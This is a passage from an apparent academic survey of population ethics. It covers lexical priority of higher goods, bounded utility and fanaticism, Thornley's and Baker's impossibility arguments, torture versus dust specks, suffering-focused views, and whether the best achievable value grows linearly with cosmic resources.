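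This repair also weakens the claim of superiority. If utility measures value, the ceiling contradicts Griffin's claim about drab years, and the higher good outranks the lower one only because the lower good's value is capped. If utility instead reflects how we should treat risk, the drab years can keep their full value, as Beckstead and Thomas allow. But then we have to be extremely averse to risk when we already have a lot of the lower good.

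*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) shows that combining bounded utilities with an additive ranking of outcomes can favour prospects that are better for no one and worse for some. Suppose we toss a coin and, if it lands heads, give each of 100 people 1.1 units of pleasure. Alternatively, we choose 50 of them at random and give each 1 unit. Everyone has a half chance of a benefit either way, but the benefit from the coin toss is larger. If we take *c* as 1, the coin toss has an expected utility of about 0.50 and the alternative about 0.98. The guaranteed total of 50 therefore ranks well above the even chance of 110, although it is worse for all 100 people.

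In *Absolutism and its Limits*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2023) consider the same strategy of putting a bound on the value of minor things, in order to compare the risk of an innocent person's death with minor ailments. They think this is more promising than treating lives as infinitely more important, which would mean that nothing minor could justify any risk to a life. But they argue that the bound creates many problems of its own.

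### Small risks in place of small steps

Uncertainty also revives the sequence argument. Defenders of superior goods can answer it by treating the loss of autonomy as a large step. The same answer bears on Gustaf Arrhenius's six impossibility theorems, each of which shows that no ranking of populations can satisfy a few plausible conditions at once. The theorems assume that a finite series of slight differences in welfare connects any two levels. Without this assumption, a lexical ranking of total welfare satisfies every condition in four of the theorems. The other two include a condition that is much less plausible without the assumption.

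Thornley (2021), in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect axiology (independently of finite fine-grainedness)*, answers by replacing small losses with small risks of a large loss. The simplest of his theorems uses three conditions:

- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If everyone in one population is equally well off, and better off than everyone in another population of the same size, the first population is better.
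- **Quality.** Some number of very good lives is at least as good as any number of barely good lives.
- **Risky Quantity.** For any group of good lives, there is some fixed, possibly tiny, increase in the risk that they all fall to the next lower positive level that we can always make up for by adding enough lives at the lower level.

Suppose that a million very good lives satisfy Quality, and that the next level down has pleasure but no autonomy. The fixed increase in risk could be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. In Thornley's illustration, a coin with this probability of landing heads, tossed a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, would have had a chance of less than 10⁻⁷³ of landing heads even once.

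We raise the risk by 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and add enough lives at the lower level to compensate. After 10¹⁰⁰ such steps, the original million people are certain to fall to the lower level. By transitivity, some large population at that level is at least as good as the original million lives. We can repeat this procedure for each remaining level until all the lives are barely good. By Egalitarian Dominance, making all of these lives slightly better, but still barely good, gives us a population that is better than the original million, and this contradicts Quality.

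The proof requires a finite number of welfare levels, but the gaps between them can be as large as we like. It doesn't assume completeness, continuity or expected utility theory. A lexical ranking satisfies Quality and Egalitarian Dominance, so it must violate Risky Quantity. If each of the million lives contains one unit of autonomy, the first increase in risk lowers the expected amount by 10⁻⁹⁴ units, and no number of lives without autonomy can restore it. The repair with a ceiling also violates Risky Quantity. The added lives may compensate for the first few increases in risk, but eventually the lower goods are so close to their limit that they can't make up for another.

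Thornley proves similar results for the rest of Arrhenius's theorems. One replaces Risky Quantity with two conditions about trade-offs between existing people. For example, raising enough other lives from barely good to very good should be able to make up for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ increase in one person's risk of a debilitating harm.

Given these theorems, defenders of the lexical view can no longer claim that it satisfies all the plausible conditions at once. They now have to say that an unimaginably small risk can matter more than any number of additional happy lives. But the theorems don't show that we should accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Total utilitarianism still implies that conclusion, and it satisfies Risky Quantity only by violating Quality.

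### Fanaticism

Huemer thinks the most straightforward way to avoid these problems is to give up lexical priority. On an Archimedean theory, a reason that has weight *W* when it certainly applies can have weight *pW* when it applies with probability *p*. A one-in-a-billion chance of a masterpiece then counts for a billionth as much as a guaranteed one. But if value has no upper limit, this leads to *fanaticism*, the conclusion that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than the certainty of a very large one.

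Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a story. You are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each swap multiplies the number of years by 10 and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

| Exchanges | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
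|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 in 10²² |

Each exchange multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. If each year adds the same value, you should therefore accept all 50,000 exchanges, even though you will then almost certainly die that night.

The story doesn't depend on expected value or on these particular numbers. Suppose that a large enough increase in the size of a good can always make up for a slight drop in its probability. Then we can bring the probability as close to zero as we like in a finite number of steps, each of which is an improvement. By transitivity, the last prospect is better than the certain good we began with. So every theory must deny transitivity or be what Beckstead and Thomas call "reckless" or "timid". Recklessness is essentially fanaticism. On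 a timid theory, at some point no increase in the size of a good can make up for a slight drop in its probability.

A lexical view has the same problem. If higher goods have no upper limit, the devil can offer years of Haydn's life instead of years of happiness, and the expected amount of the higher good still grows at every step. Such a view is fanatical about higher goods, and it also ranks any chance of a higher good above any certain amount of a lower one.

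The usual way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value, but this makes our choices depend on things we can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant galaxy that will contain *n* happy people with probability *p*, and otherwise none. We have two options. The first creates *n* happy people here with a tiny probability *q*, in a case where the distant galaxy is empty. The second creates *N* happy people here with probability *p*, in exactly the case where the distant galaxy has people. Suppose *N* is a trillion times *n*, and *p* is a trillion times *q*. The second option seems obviously better. In the universe as a whole, though, the first option gives *n* people with probability *p* + *q*, and the second gives *n* + *N* people with probability *p*. For some numbers like these, a timid theory must hold that no increase in *N* could make up for the slight drop in probability from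 *p* + *q* to *p*, so the second option isn't better.

A limit can also imply extreme caution. Suppose 10¹⁰ happy years would bring you very close to it, and you can choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives you 10¹⁰ happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. If 10¹⁰ years would bring you close enough to the limit, the extra second of misery matters more than the additional happy years, so you should choose the first bet.

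Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) tries to explain why value should have a limit. It proposes that the value of a world depends partly on how much variety it contains, so near-copies of existing experiences eventually add very little. On this view, there is a principled reason to stop accepting worse odds for a tenfold increase in welfare once the increase would only add more of what the world already has in abundance. If a guaranteed outcome has 90 per cent of the greatest possible value, it is better than any gamble that has less than a 90 per cent chance of a better outcome and otherwise yields nothing of value.

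This makes the limit seem less arbitrary than a bare ceiling would. It doesn't remove the other problems with timidity, because the value of what we do here can still depend on what exists in distant galaxies. Forethought accepts that the view violates separability, but argues that it does so in a more limited way than most other non-separable views. It is also less clear that the explanation works for the devil's original offer, because more happy years might contain more variety for a very long time. And someone who thinks that another copy of a wonderful year is worth as much as the first will not accept that there is a point at which to stop.

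If we reject any limit, games with no largest prize create a problem. In the St Petersburg gamble, the chance of winning 2 units of value is 1/2, the chance of winning 4 is 1/4, the chance of winning 8 is 1/8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. But every prize is finite, so the gamble is better than each of its possible outcomes, which is very hard to make sense of. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical theory faces a similar problem unless it rejects transitivity or the principle that a prospect is at least as good as another if it is sure to turn out at least as well.

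The possibility of infinite goods makes the rival more like the lexical view it was meant to replace. If some chance of a large finite good is better than a certain good, then the same chance of an infinite good should be better too. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that a fanatical theory must rank any positive chance of an infinite good above any certain finite one, and they note that this violates continuity. Suppose that eternal happiness has some tiny probability, and that most of our acts slightly change it. Finite goods would then almost never determine what we should do, just as pleasure almost never does on a lexical view. The lexical problem arises more easily, since it requires only ordinary goods such as friendship or autonomy, while this one requires some chance of an infinite good. But we can hardly be certain that there is no such chance, so someone who rejects lexical rankings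 because they let tiny probabilities determine what we should do needs either a limit on value or some other reason to set infinite goods aside.

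## Are some harms beyond compensation by any amount of good?

The rankings discussed so far mostly compare goods with other goods, but people make similar claims about harms. One, which we can call *superiority among harms*, is that a grave harm such as torture is worse than any number of slight harms such as mild headaches. Another, *non-compensation*, is that no amount of good can make up for a grave harm. Neither claim implies the other, though they are easy to confuse because both express the feeling that torture is uniquely bad.

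Suppose we measure value with Nebel's pairs of numbers, and a life of torture is (−1, 0), a headache is (0, −1) and an excellent life is (1, 0). Torture is then worse than any number of headaches. But one life of torture and two excellent lives add up to (1, 0), which is better than (0, 0), so enough good can make up for torture.

Non-compensation can hold on its own if the total value of happiness can never reach a ceiling of, say, 1 million units, while harms add up without limit. Knutsson (2016) describes such a ceiling in a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord. No amount of happiness could then make up for a life of torture with a value of −2 million, but 2,000,001 headaches with a value of −1 each would be worse than the torture.

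### Torture and dust specks

John Henry Newman stated an extreme form of superiority among harms in an 1850 lecture. According to the Catholic Church, he said, it would be better for everyone on earth to starve to death in agony than for one person to tell a deliberate lie or steal a farthing. On this view, sin is worse than pain in the way Ross thought virtue was better than pleasure, and Price's objection about the venial sin applies here too. But Newman's claim doesn't imply that nothing could make up for a sin. Knutsson mentions John Hick's remark that, according to Christian theodicy, the Kingdom of God is so good that it outweighs all finite evils.

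Recent discussions usually compare pains with other pains. In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3↑↑↑3 people each to get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. That number is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, containing more than seven trillion 3s. If each speck is slightly bad and the badness adds up, the specks are far worse than the torture.

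Those who think the torture is worse need to explain why the specks don't add up to something as bad. Knutsson describes two proposals. Dale Dorsey appeals to the importance of life projects, which torture can destroy but specks of dust leave intact, however many people get one. Justin Klocksiem distinguishes mere discomfort, such as a mosquito bite, from genuine pain, such as a broken bone, and thinks a long enough episode of pain is worse than any amount of discomfort. Dorsey's proposal fits the torture case better, because Klocksiem counts even a skinned knee as genuine pain, and it's much less obvious that enough pain from skinned knees would be worse than any amount of discomfort.

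Alastair Norcross argued in 1997 that enough headaches would be worse than a premature death, and that we already accept similar trades. A lower speed limit would save lives, and its main drawback would be inconvenience to many drivers. Yet few people think we ought to lower the limit on every fast road to 50 miles an hour, let alone 20. If one death were worse than any number of small inconveniences, we should keep lowering the limit as long as this saved anyone.

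The speed limit may be fairer than the torture because every driver shares in both the risk and the convenience, whereas the torture victim gets nothing in return, but this doesn't explain why the deaths would be less bad. A better reply to Norcross's example is that slow roads take away time with family, make some jobs impractical and delay ambulances, so people who accept a higher limit may be weighing lives against much more than convenience. The example is therefore good evidence that saving a life doesn't outrank every other consideration, but weaker evidence about dust specks.

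Norcross can reach the verdict about specks through a sequence of harms, each slightly milder than the last and affecting more people, which raises the same questions about breaks as a sequence of goods. He also distrusts our intuitions about very large numbers, as Broome and Huemer do.

### Suffering that happiness can't outweigh

Philosophers who think some harms are beyond compensation disagree about which goods fail to compensate for them. Jamie Mayerfeld holds that the lifelong bliss of any number of people couldn't make up for the lifelong torture of one. Knutsson points out that this leaves open whether some other good could. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius and the writer David Pearce go further and hold that no good could make up for the worst suffering, and Schopenhauer seems to have agreed. These views are often called suffering-focused because they prioritize preventing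 terrible suffering over creating happiness.

Some defenders of this view appeal to stories such as Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one neglected child. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who leave. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, doubts that this is because they think the city's happiness can't outweigh the child's suffering. Leaving does nothing for the child, so it makes more sense as a refusal to take part in a wrong. To test this, he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her misery, but rescuing her would destroy that happiness. He no longer has the same reaction, although Mayerfeld says his own intuition about such cases survives a similar change.

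In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord argues against several views on which some harms cannot be compensated. The simplest is that no amount of happiness can outweigh even the slightest suffering. Ord imagines a utopia in which someone pricks her thumb on a rose thorn, but the pleasure of smelling the rose makes up for the pain. On the simple view, it would be better to reduce everyone in the utopia to a life of muzak and potatoes if this prevented the pinprick. Most people who believe that some harms cannot be compensated would also reject this, and claim only that suffering beyond some threshold cannot be outweighed.

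Ord's objection to thresholds begins with a million people in agony. We reduce the intensity of their pain by barely detectable steps until each of them feels only a pinprick, and then reduce their number until one person is left. If no step involves an infinite difference in badness, the original agony is only finitely many times worse than one pinprick. A happy year can presumably outweigh a pinprick. If we can also keep adding happiness until its value is as many times greater as we like, then some amount of happiness outweighs the agony. Someone who accepts a threshold must therefore believe one of three things:

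- A barely detectable increase in the intensity of suffering can make it infinitely worse.
- One more pinprick can make a number of pinpricks infinitely worse.
- There is some tiny improvement in value that no amount of additional happiness could bring about.

Knutsson has three replies. The first is that a defender can claim that some suffering is worse than any number of other things without calling it infinitely worse. This is right, but it only removes the word "infinitely" from Ord's first two options. The second is that the threshold may be vague, but, as with goods, vagueness doesn't make the difference across it any smaller. The third is the ceiling on happiness, which avoids any sharp jump in the badness of suffering. It seems to be a form of Ord's third option, though it sounds less strange given that each new happy life would add so little only in a world that already contained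 a vast amount of happiness.

Ord thinks a different objection is more serious. He says people often accept some suffering for greater happiness, as when they go to the gym or sprint for a bus to get to the theatre. Suppose that everyone would gladly accept a certain amount of suffering for twice as much happiness. If the suffering still counts for more than the happiness, the trade could make the outcome worse even though it is better for each of them. Knutsson answers that a healthy person at the gym may not be suffering at all, and that exercise prevents a good deal of suffering later.

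This answers Ord's examples but not his objection, since we can imagine someone who would accept a minute of agony for a century of bliss. Mogensen's formulation of non-compensation gives a better answer. He applies the threshold to the welfare of whole lives, so we count the good things in a life before asking whether it was terrible. If the century of bliss makes the person's life better overall, it also makes the outcome better. On this formulation, no amount of happiness for other people can make up for a life that is terrible even after we count everything good in it.

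### What connects the two claims

Mogensen also shows that superiority among harms implies non-compensation if we add one premise. Suppose that one life of torture is worse than any number of barely bad lives, meaning lives that are only just not worth living. (If we suppose this only of ten billion lives of torture, the reasoning that turns weak superiority into strong gets us to one, assuming completeness, transitivity and separability.) If we add that, for any number of good lives, some number of barely bad lives outweighs them, it follows that no number of good lives can compensate for one life of torture.

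By the additional premise, adding a million wonderful lives to the world would be bad if enough barely bad lives, say a trillion, were added too. Adding one life of torture instead of those trillion lives would be even worse. So adding a million wonderful lives along with one life of torture is bad, and the same reasoning applies to any number of wonderful lives.

Mogensen thinks the most serious problem with this conclusion is that it seems to favour human extinction, because the future will almost certainly contain some terrible lives. We could avoid the step from ten billion lives to one by giving up completeness, but this helps very little. He cites an estimate that the expected number of future people is 10²⁸. For the expected number of lives of torture to stay below ten billion, each person's chance of having one would have to be less than one in a billion billion. The Center for Reducing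 Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* notes that a view about the value of suffering needn't by itself permit anyone to destroy the world, since we can combine it with other values that forbid this. That is a good answer to the charge that such views license violence, but it doesn't change which outcome is better on these views, even if humanity died out painlessly by accident.

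One can accept superiority among harms without non-compensation by rejecting the additional premise. On Nebel's lexical ranking, an excellent life at (1, 0) and a trillion barely bad lives, each at (0, −1), add up to (1, −1,000,000,000,000), which is still better than no lives at all. This is hard to accept if the trillion are people who would each have been slightly better off never existing, but it may be easier if they are simple animals. Mogensen suggests that many wild animals, and perhaps the roughly nine billion chickens that American farms raised for meat in 2007, have lives that are at worst just below the level worth living. If so, someone who rejects the premise can say that the best human lives outweigh all of these animals' lives.

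### Baker's argument

Baker (2024), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, uses the way good and bad lives outweigh each other to argue against lexical views in general. He calls the best lives heavenly and the worst hellish. He assumes transitivity and separability, and also that adding a good life always makes a population better and adding a bad one always makes it worse. A population is good if it is better than no population at all. The argument has three further premises:

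- **Superior good lives.** Some number of heavenly lives is better than any number of barely good lives.
- **Exchangeable bad lives.** For any number of hellish lives, some number of barely bad lives would be worse.
- **Outweighing.** For any number of barely bad lives, there is some number of barely good lives that would make the combined population good.

Suppose that 100 heavenly lives are enough to satisfy the premise about superior good lives, and consider a billion hellish lives. By exchangeability, some number of barely bad lives, say a quadrillion, would be worse than these. By outweighing, some number of barely good lives, say two quadrillion, would make up for the quadrillion barely bad ones, so the combined population is good. Replacing the two quadrillion barely good lives with 100 heavenly ones makes the population better, and then replacing the quadrillion barely bad lives with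 a billion hellish ones makes it better again. So 100 heavenly lives and a billion hellish lives form a good population. The same argument works for any number of hellish lives, so the 100 heavenly lives would make up for any number of them.

Baker calls this the *Repugnant Elitist Conclusion* and thinks it refutes any view that implies it. It is very hard to believe that a hundred people's bliss could make up for any amount of torture, however large. So anyone who defends superior good lives has to reject another premise.

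One way to reject exchangeability is to hold that enough hellish lives are worse than any number of barely bad ones. Baker's main argument against this uses a sequence of lives that contain nothing but pain, running from a long life of agony to a single second of barely noticeable pain. Each life is either half a second shorter or slightly less painful than the one before. If hellish lives are worse in this way, then somewhere in the sequence no number of lives at one level would be worse than a single life at the level before. Baker finds this incredible, since ten billion lives that are terrible but not quite hellish would surely be worse than one hellish life.

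This argument is weaker against someone who already accepts superior goods, because a separable lexical view has to accept a similar break among good lives. Baker acknowledges the parallel, but he bases his argument on bad lives because he finds a break there much less plausible and expects many readers to agree. Someone who finds the two breaks equally plausible can reject exchangeability without taking on a new kind of problem.

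The alternative is to reject outweighing and say that one barely bad life together with any number of barely good lives is never good. Baker accepts that this blocks the argument but thinks it is poorly motivated, because each barely good life is supposed to make the world better. One possible motivation comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz's work on incommensurability. Adding good lives might bring a mixed population closer to being better than nothing without ever getting it there. An anonymous referee suggested another motivation, based on Johan Gustafsson's proposal that there are many levels of welfare between good and bad lives. Barely bad lives might then be much worse than barely good ones. Baker replies that this gap isn't enough to undermine outweighing. Barely bad lives would have to be more bad than barely good lives are good, and Gustafsson's proposal doesn't imply that.

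Baker gives names to the resulting positions. The table shows what each one accepts and one of the costs he finds in it.

| View | Superior good lives? | Superior bad lives? | Outweighing? | A cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosy View | Yes | No | Yes | Some number of heavenly lives makes up for any number of hellish ones |
| Revised Rosy View | Yes | No | No | One barely bad life with any number of barely good ones is never good |
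| Somber View | No | Yes | Yes | One hellish life with any number of heavenly ones is never good |
| Heavy Tails | Yes | Yes | Yes | One heavenly life with any number of barely bad ones is never bad |
| Revised Heavy Tails | Yes | Yes | No | Enough heavenly lives make up for any number of barely bad ones |

Baker at first finds Heavy Tails the most plausible of these views and later treats the Revised Rosy View as a live option too, but he endorses neither. He thinks the drawbacks of lexical views bring them closer in plausibility to ordinary totalism, which accepts the Repugnant Conclusion but is much simpler. Ordinary totalism also implies, however, that enough barely good lives could make up for any number of hellish ones. Baker is willing to consider that creating the barely good lives might lead to the better outcome, but he doesn't accept that we should create them instead of relieving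 the extreme suffering of people who already exist.

### Must goods and harms mirror each other?

Heavy Tails is symmetrical, since it has superior lives at both ends and lets heavenly and hellish lives outweigh each other, but a lexical ranking doesn't have to be. Suppose we compare populations first by the number of hellish lives, where fewer is better, then by the number of heavenly lives, and then by the total value of all the lives in between, moving to the next only to break a tie. This ranking is complete, transitive and separable. Heavenly lives are superior to barely good ones and hellish lives are worse than any number of barely bad ones, yet no number of heavenly lives can make up for a single hellish one. If we swap the first two comparisons, one heavenly life makes up for any number of hellish ones. For a symmetrical ranking, we can first compare the number of heavenly lives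 minus the number of hellish ones.

So we need a reason outside the mathematics for choosing one of these rankings. Baker uses the symmetrical version in Heavy Tails partly because he finds it natural, and partly because if heavenly lives couldn't outweigh hellish ones, the future would probably not be good, however many heavenly lives it contained. He grants that people can reasonably disagree about this.

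One of the best explanations of superior goods doesn't apply easily to harms. Carlson, in a passage Knutsson quotes, appeals to a combination of goods, as Nebel does, and adds that more of a single good can keep improving an impoverished life without ever making it excellent. But enough pain can make a life hellish without any other evil, and pain seems to come in degrees. Someone who accepts superior goods for Carlson's reason might therefore accept them only among good lives. If she also accepts outweighing, she is committed to the Rosy View, on which enough heavenly lives make up for any amount of torture. To avoid that, she could look for a threshold in suffering too, perhaps the point at which pain is so intense that a person can no longer think or care about anything else.

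## Does the value of the best achievable outcome grow in proportion to resources?

The available matter and energy limit how many heavenly or hellish lives there could ever be. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated this limit for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it has 10¹³ stars, that advanced technology could get 10⁴² computing operations per second out of each, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could then support about 10³⁸ human lives every century, so each second of delay in settling it means about 10²⁹ fewer lives. If we count only biological humans and assume that an average star can support ten billion of them, each second of delay still means more than ten trillion fewer lives.

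These are numbers of lives, and it takes a further premise to turn them into amounts of value. Beckstead explicitly assumes that if the expected size of humanity's future influence is astronomically great, then so is the expected value of the future. Bostrom thinks this holds for many theories of value, including those that count relationships, noble character and the appreciation of beauty as well as pleasure, as long as the theory doesn't discount the future or count one person's welfare for less because many other happy people exist. He adds that if one part of the good is diversity, which may get harder to increase as the population grows, the conclusion still holds as long as some other significant part keeps adding up. On this view, a larger civilisation is better because it has more of the same kinds of value that a smaller one already had.

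### Repeating the best arrangement

Suppose we divide a civilisation's resources into parcels of equal size. Assume that the value of the whole is the sum of the values of the parcels, that the same things are possible in each, and that what we do in one doesn't affect what we can do in another. Let *v* be the most value that one parcel can hold. With *n* parcels we can achieve *nv* by repeating the best arrangement in every parcel, and we can't achieve more because no parcel can hold more than *v*. The best achievable value is therefore *nv*, which grows in proportion to resources.

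This may surprise pluralists, who think there are several kinds of good. If a unit of resources can produce either 5 units of value from friendship or 4 from knowledge, and these values add up, the best plan produces friendship everywhere and no knowledge at all. A pluralist can avoid this result if the goods enhance each other within a parcel, so that the best arrangement contains both, but the best plan will still be to repeat that mixture.

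The argument uses additivity, which is a stronger condition than separability. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, point out that an additive ranking, as they define it, is complete and Archimedean, while a separable ranking may be neither. However, a lexical ranking of pairs of values leads to the same plan. If the best parcel is worth (3, 10), then *n* copies of it are worth (3*n*, 10*n*), and no other use of *n* parcels ranks higher.

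The parcels also have to be large enough to contain whatever is valuable. Suppose that ten units of resources can support a great civilisation worth 100, but that any smaller amount produces only 1 unit of value per unit of resources. The best achievable value is 9 with nine units of resources, 100 with ten, 200 with twenty and 205 with twenty-five. Value grows much faster than resources between nine units and ten, but it averages about 10 per unit once resources can support many such civilisations. Linear growth at very large scales is therefore compatible with new kinds of value appearing at some smaller scale. It rules out only value per unit continuing to rise as wholes get larger and larger.

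### Linear, superlinear and bounded views

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) classify theories of value by how the best achievable value grows with resources. They define amounts of value using gambles, with extinction worth 0 and a best feasible future worth 1. A future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 50% chance of a best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction.

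Moorhouse and MacAskill assume the four axioms of expected utility theory to ensure that these numbers exist. This excludes lexical rankings of prospects, which violate continuity. They don't claim that every view that violates the axioms is unreasonable, so their case against the alternatives to linear growth is not a case against superior goods. Defining value by gambles also makes attitudes to risk part of value. Someone might think that two flourishing galaxies are twice as good as one, but not have a linear view on this definition, because she would refuse to risk one for a slightly better than even chance of two.

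If value grows linearly with resources, the Milky Way at its best would have only one 20-billionth of the achievable value, since about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Using all of them wouldn't guarantee most of that value, because most uses of resources may be far worse than the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey as evidence that experiences differ greatly in value. More than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about the best use of a galaxy, because it relies on people's memories of human experiences. But if experiences do differ greatly in value, a huge and pleasant civilisation could still fall far short of what its resources allowed.

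Many people will find linear views too extreme. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any one time live free and wonderfully happy lives in our solar system. There are about 10²² stars within reach, so a linear view implies that a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guarantee of this utopia. Even that ranking is hard to accept, though one can accept it and still think it would be wrong to take the gamble.

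Value could grow superlinearly, or faster than in proportion to resources, because of the way civilisations work. Suppose that each person's welfare is proportional to the total stock of science, which everyone contributes to and shares. If doubling the population doubles the stock, total welfare quadruples. A total utilitarian can accept this, since value is still a sum over people, but it violates the assumption that what we do in one parcel doesn't affect what we can do in another. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that practical gains of this kind, such as those from specialisation and trade, level off at large enough scales.

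They consider it very implausible that value itself is superlinear. In a footnote, they object that such a view violates separability, and they call it "ultra-fanatical" because it implies that a high probability of extinction is worth accepting for a chance of settling space slightly faster.

The second problem is much more serious if value grows steeply with resources than if its growth is only mildly superlinear. Suppose that settling space earlier would give us 1 per cent more resources. On a linear view, it would be worth accepting a risk of extinction of up to about 1 per cent in exchange. If value grows with the square of resources, the acceptable risk is about 2 per cent. It reaches 63 per cent only if value grows with roughly the hundredth power. But when the potential gain is large, even a mildly superlinear view justifies taking a gamble with a lower chance of success than a linear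 view would.

The separability objection is more general. If value is the square of the resources put to good use anywhere in the universe, then adding one unit to an empty universe adds 1, and adding it to a universe that has 1,000 units adds 2,001. How much good we do would depend on galaxies we'll never see. A defender could answer that only things that interact form a whole. Value might then grow superlinearly within a connected civilisation, or a single large mind, and add up across civilisations that never meet. This avoids the most troubling violation of separability, because the value of what we do would no longer depend on distant galaxies. The defender would still have to explain why a larger whole would have more value per unit.

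Value could also grow without limit but more slowly than resources. For example, doubling value might require quadrupling resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill think views of this kind are still fanatical and have almost all the problems of bounded views, which put an upper limit on value, so they concentrate on bounded views.

### A limit on the value of the universe

If a limit on value applies to the whole universe, the value of what we add may still grow almost linearly with resources, even though a limit seems to imply that additional resources soon stop mattering.

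Suppose the value of *r* units of good things is *r*/(*r* + 1), which never reaches 1. In an otherwise empty universe, one unit is worth 1/2 and ten units are worth 10/11, so ten are only about 1.8 times as good as one. If 1,000 units already exist, one more unit adds 1/(1,001 × 1,002) and ten more add 10/(1,001 × 1,011). Both amounts are tiny, but the second is about 9.9 times the first.

Only the ratio matters when we choose between prospects. In the empty universe, a gamble between ten units and nothing needs at least a 55 per cent chance of success to be as good as one unit for certain. With 1,000 units in the background, a chance of just over 10 per cent is enough, which is almost exactly what a linear view would require.

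| Units that already exist | Value of adding 10 units, compared with adding 1 | Value of adding a million units, compared with adding 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 10 | 5.7 times | 12 times |
| 1,000 | 9.9 times | about 1,001 times |
| 1 million | 10.0 times | about 500,000 times |
| 1 billion | 10.0 times | about 999,000 times |

The approximation is good only when we add much less than what already exists. With 1,000 units in the background, adding a million units is worth only about a thousand times as much as adding one. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even everything humanity could achieve would be a small addition, because on leading cosmological theories the observable universe is tiny compared with the whole, so vast numbers of alien civilisations very likely exist.

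If they are right, this kind of limit does little to prevent fanaticism. In a large enough universe, someone who accepts the limit still has to favour any long shot that a linear view favours, unless the prize is comparable in value to everything that already exists. The argument requires a finite universe, though. If the universe already contains infinitely many good lives, the formula puts its value at the limit, and nothing we add makes any difference.

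### Averages and inequality in a large world

Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for theories that have no ceiling but aren't additive. One of these is average utilitarianism, which equates a population's value with its average welfare. It seems as far from linear growth as a theory can be, because a trillion copies of a population are no better than one.

In their example, ten billion people have welfare of 1, and we can either raise everyone to 2 or create *n* new people with welfare of 1.5. Under total utilitarianism, creating the new people is better if *n* is large enough. Under average utilitarianism, raising everyone to 2 is always better, because the average would stay below 1.5 however many new people we created.

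But suppose there are also *Z* people whom our choice doesn't affect, with average welfare *c*. Adding *n* people at welfare *w* to this background changes its average by *n*(*w* − *c*)/(*Z* + *n*). If *Z* is much larger than *n*, this is very close to *n*(*w* − *c*)/*Z*, which is proportional to *n*. A large background therefore makes average utilitarianism sensitive to how many people we add. If *c* is 0.5, creating a trillion new people becomes better than raising the welfare of the ten billion once the background exceeds about 5.2 billion people.

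Average utilitarianism comes to agree with critical-level utilitarianism rather than total utilitarianism. On the critical-level view, each life adds its welfare minus a fixed amount *c*, which here is the average welfare of the background population. The best plan may still be to repeat one arrangement, but which one depends on how well off everyone else is. Suppose that a unit of resources can support either ten lives at welfare 1 or two lives at welfare 4. If *c* is 0, the ten lives are better, because they add 10 and the two lives add 8. If *c* is 0.5, the two lives are better, because they add 7 and the ten add only 5. If *c* is above 4, either addition makes things worse, and it may be best to create nobody.

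The same happens with variable-value views, on which extra lives matter less as the population grows, although Tarsney and Thomas can't say in general how large the background population has to be. Many egalitarian theories come to agree with prioritarianism, which is additive but gives more weight to improving the lives of the worse off.

One egalitarian theory ends up with a lexical ranking instead. It orders people from worst off to best off and gives each a weight that is a fixed fraction of the previous person's. With a large enough background of people unaffected by the choice, it gives absolute priority to the worse off. Tarsney and Thomas compare adding two people at welfare 99 with adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, when everyone else is at 100. If each weight is 99 per cent of the one before, a background of 1,200 people is enough to make the first option better. The worst-off person's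 gain of 1 outweighs the other person's loss of 901, because 1,200 people come between them in the ranking. This shows that a lexical ranking can arise from a theory that gives everyone an ordinary finite weight. It is also a reason to distrust the theory, since nothing about the two people explains why the worse off should have absolute priority.

How much these results matter in practice depends on the size of the real background population. Tarsney and Thomas argue that it is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population, and plausibly larger than the whole population that our actions could ever affect. In the 2020 version of their paper, they mention that at any time in its recent history, Earth has had trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals. If these animals count, the first, weaker claim is easy to accept.

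The stronger claim requires more support. Ten quintillion animals a year for 500 million years would be 5 × 10²⁷ animals, far fewer than the 10³⁸ human lives that Bostrom's supercluster could support in a century. Average utilitarianism is therefore close to linear about a future of that size only if there is a great deal of life beyond Earth. As Tarsney and Thomas acknowledge, the results also apply less easily to versions of average utilitarianism that consider only future people, since the background population would then exclude everyone who has already died.

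### A limit on the difference we make

Someone who wants resources to matter less at large scales can instead cap the value of the difference humanity makes, ignoring background value in the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that, on these views, an option can be preferable even though it makes the universe worse in the most straightforward sense.

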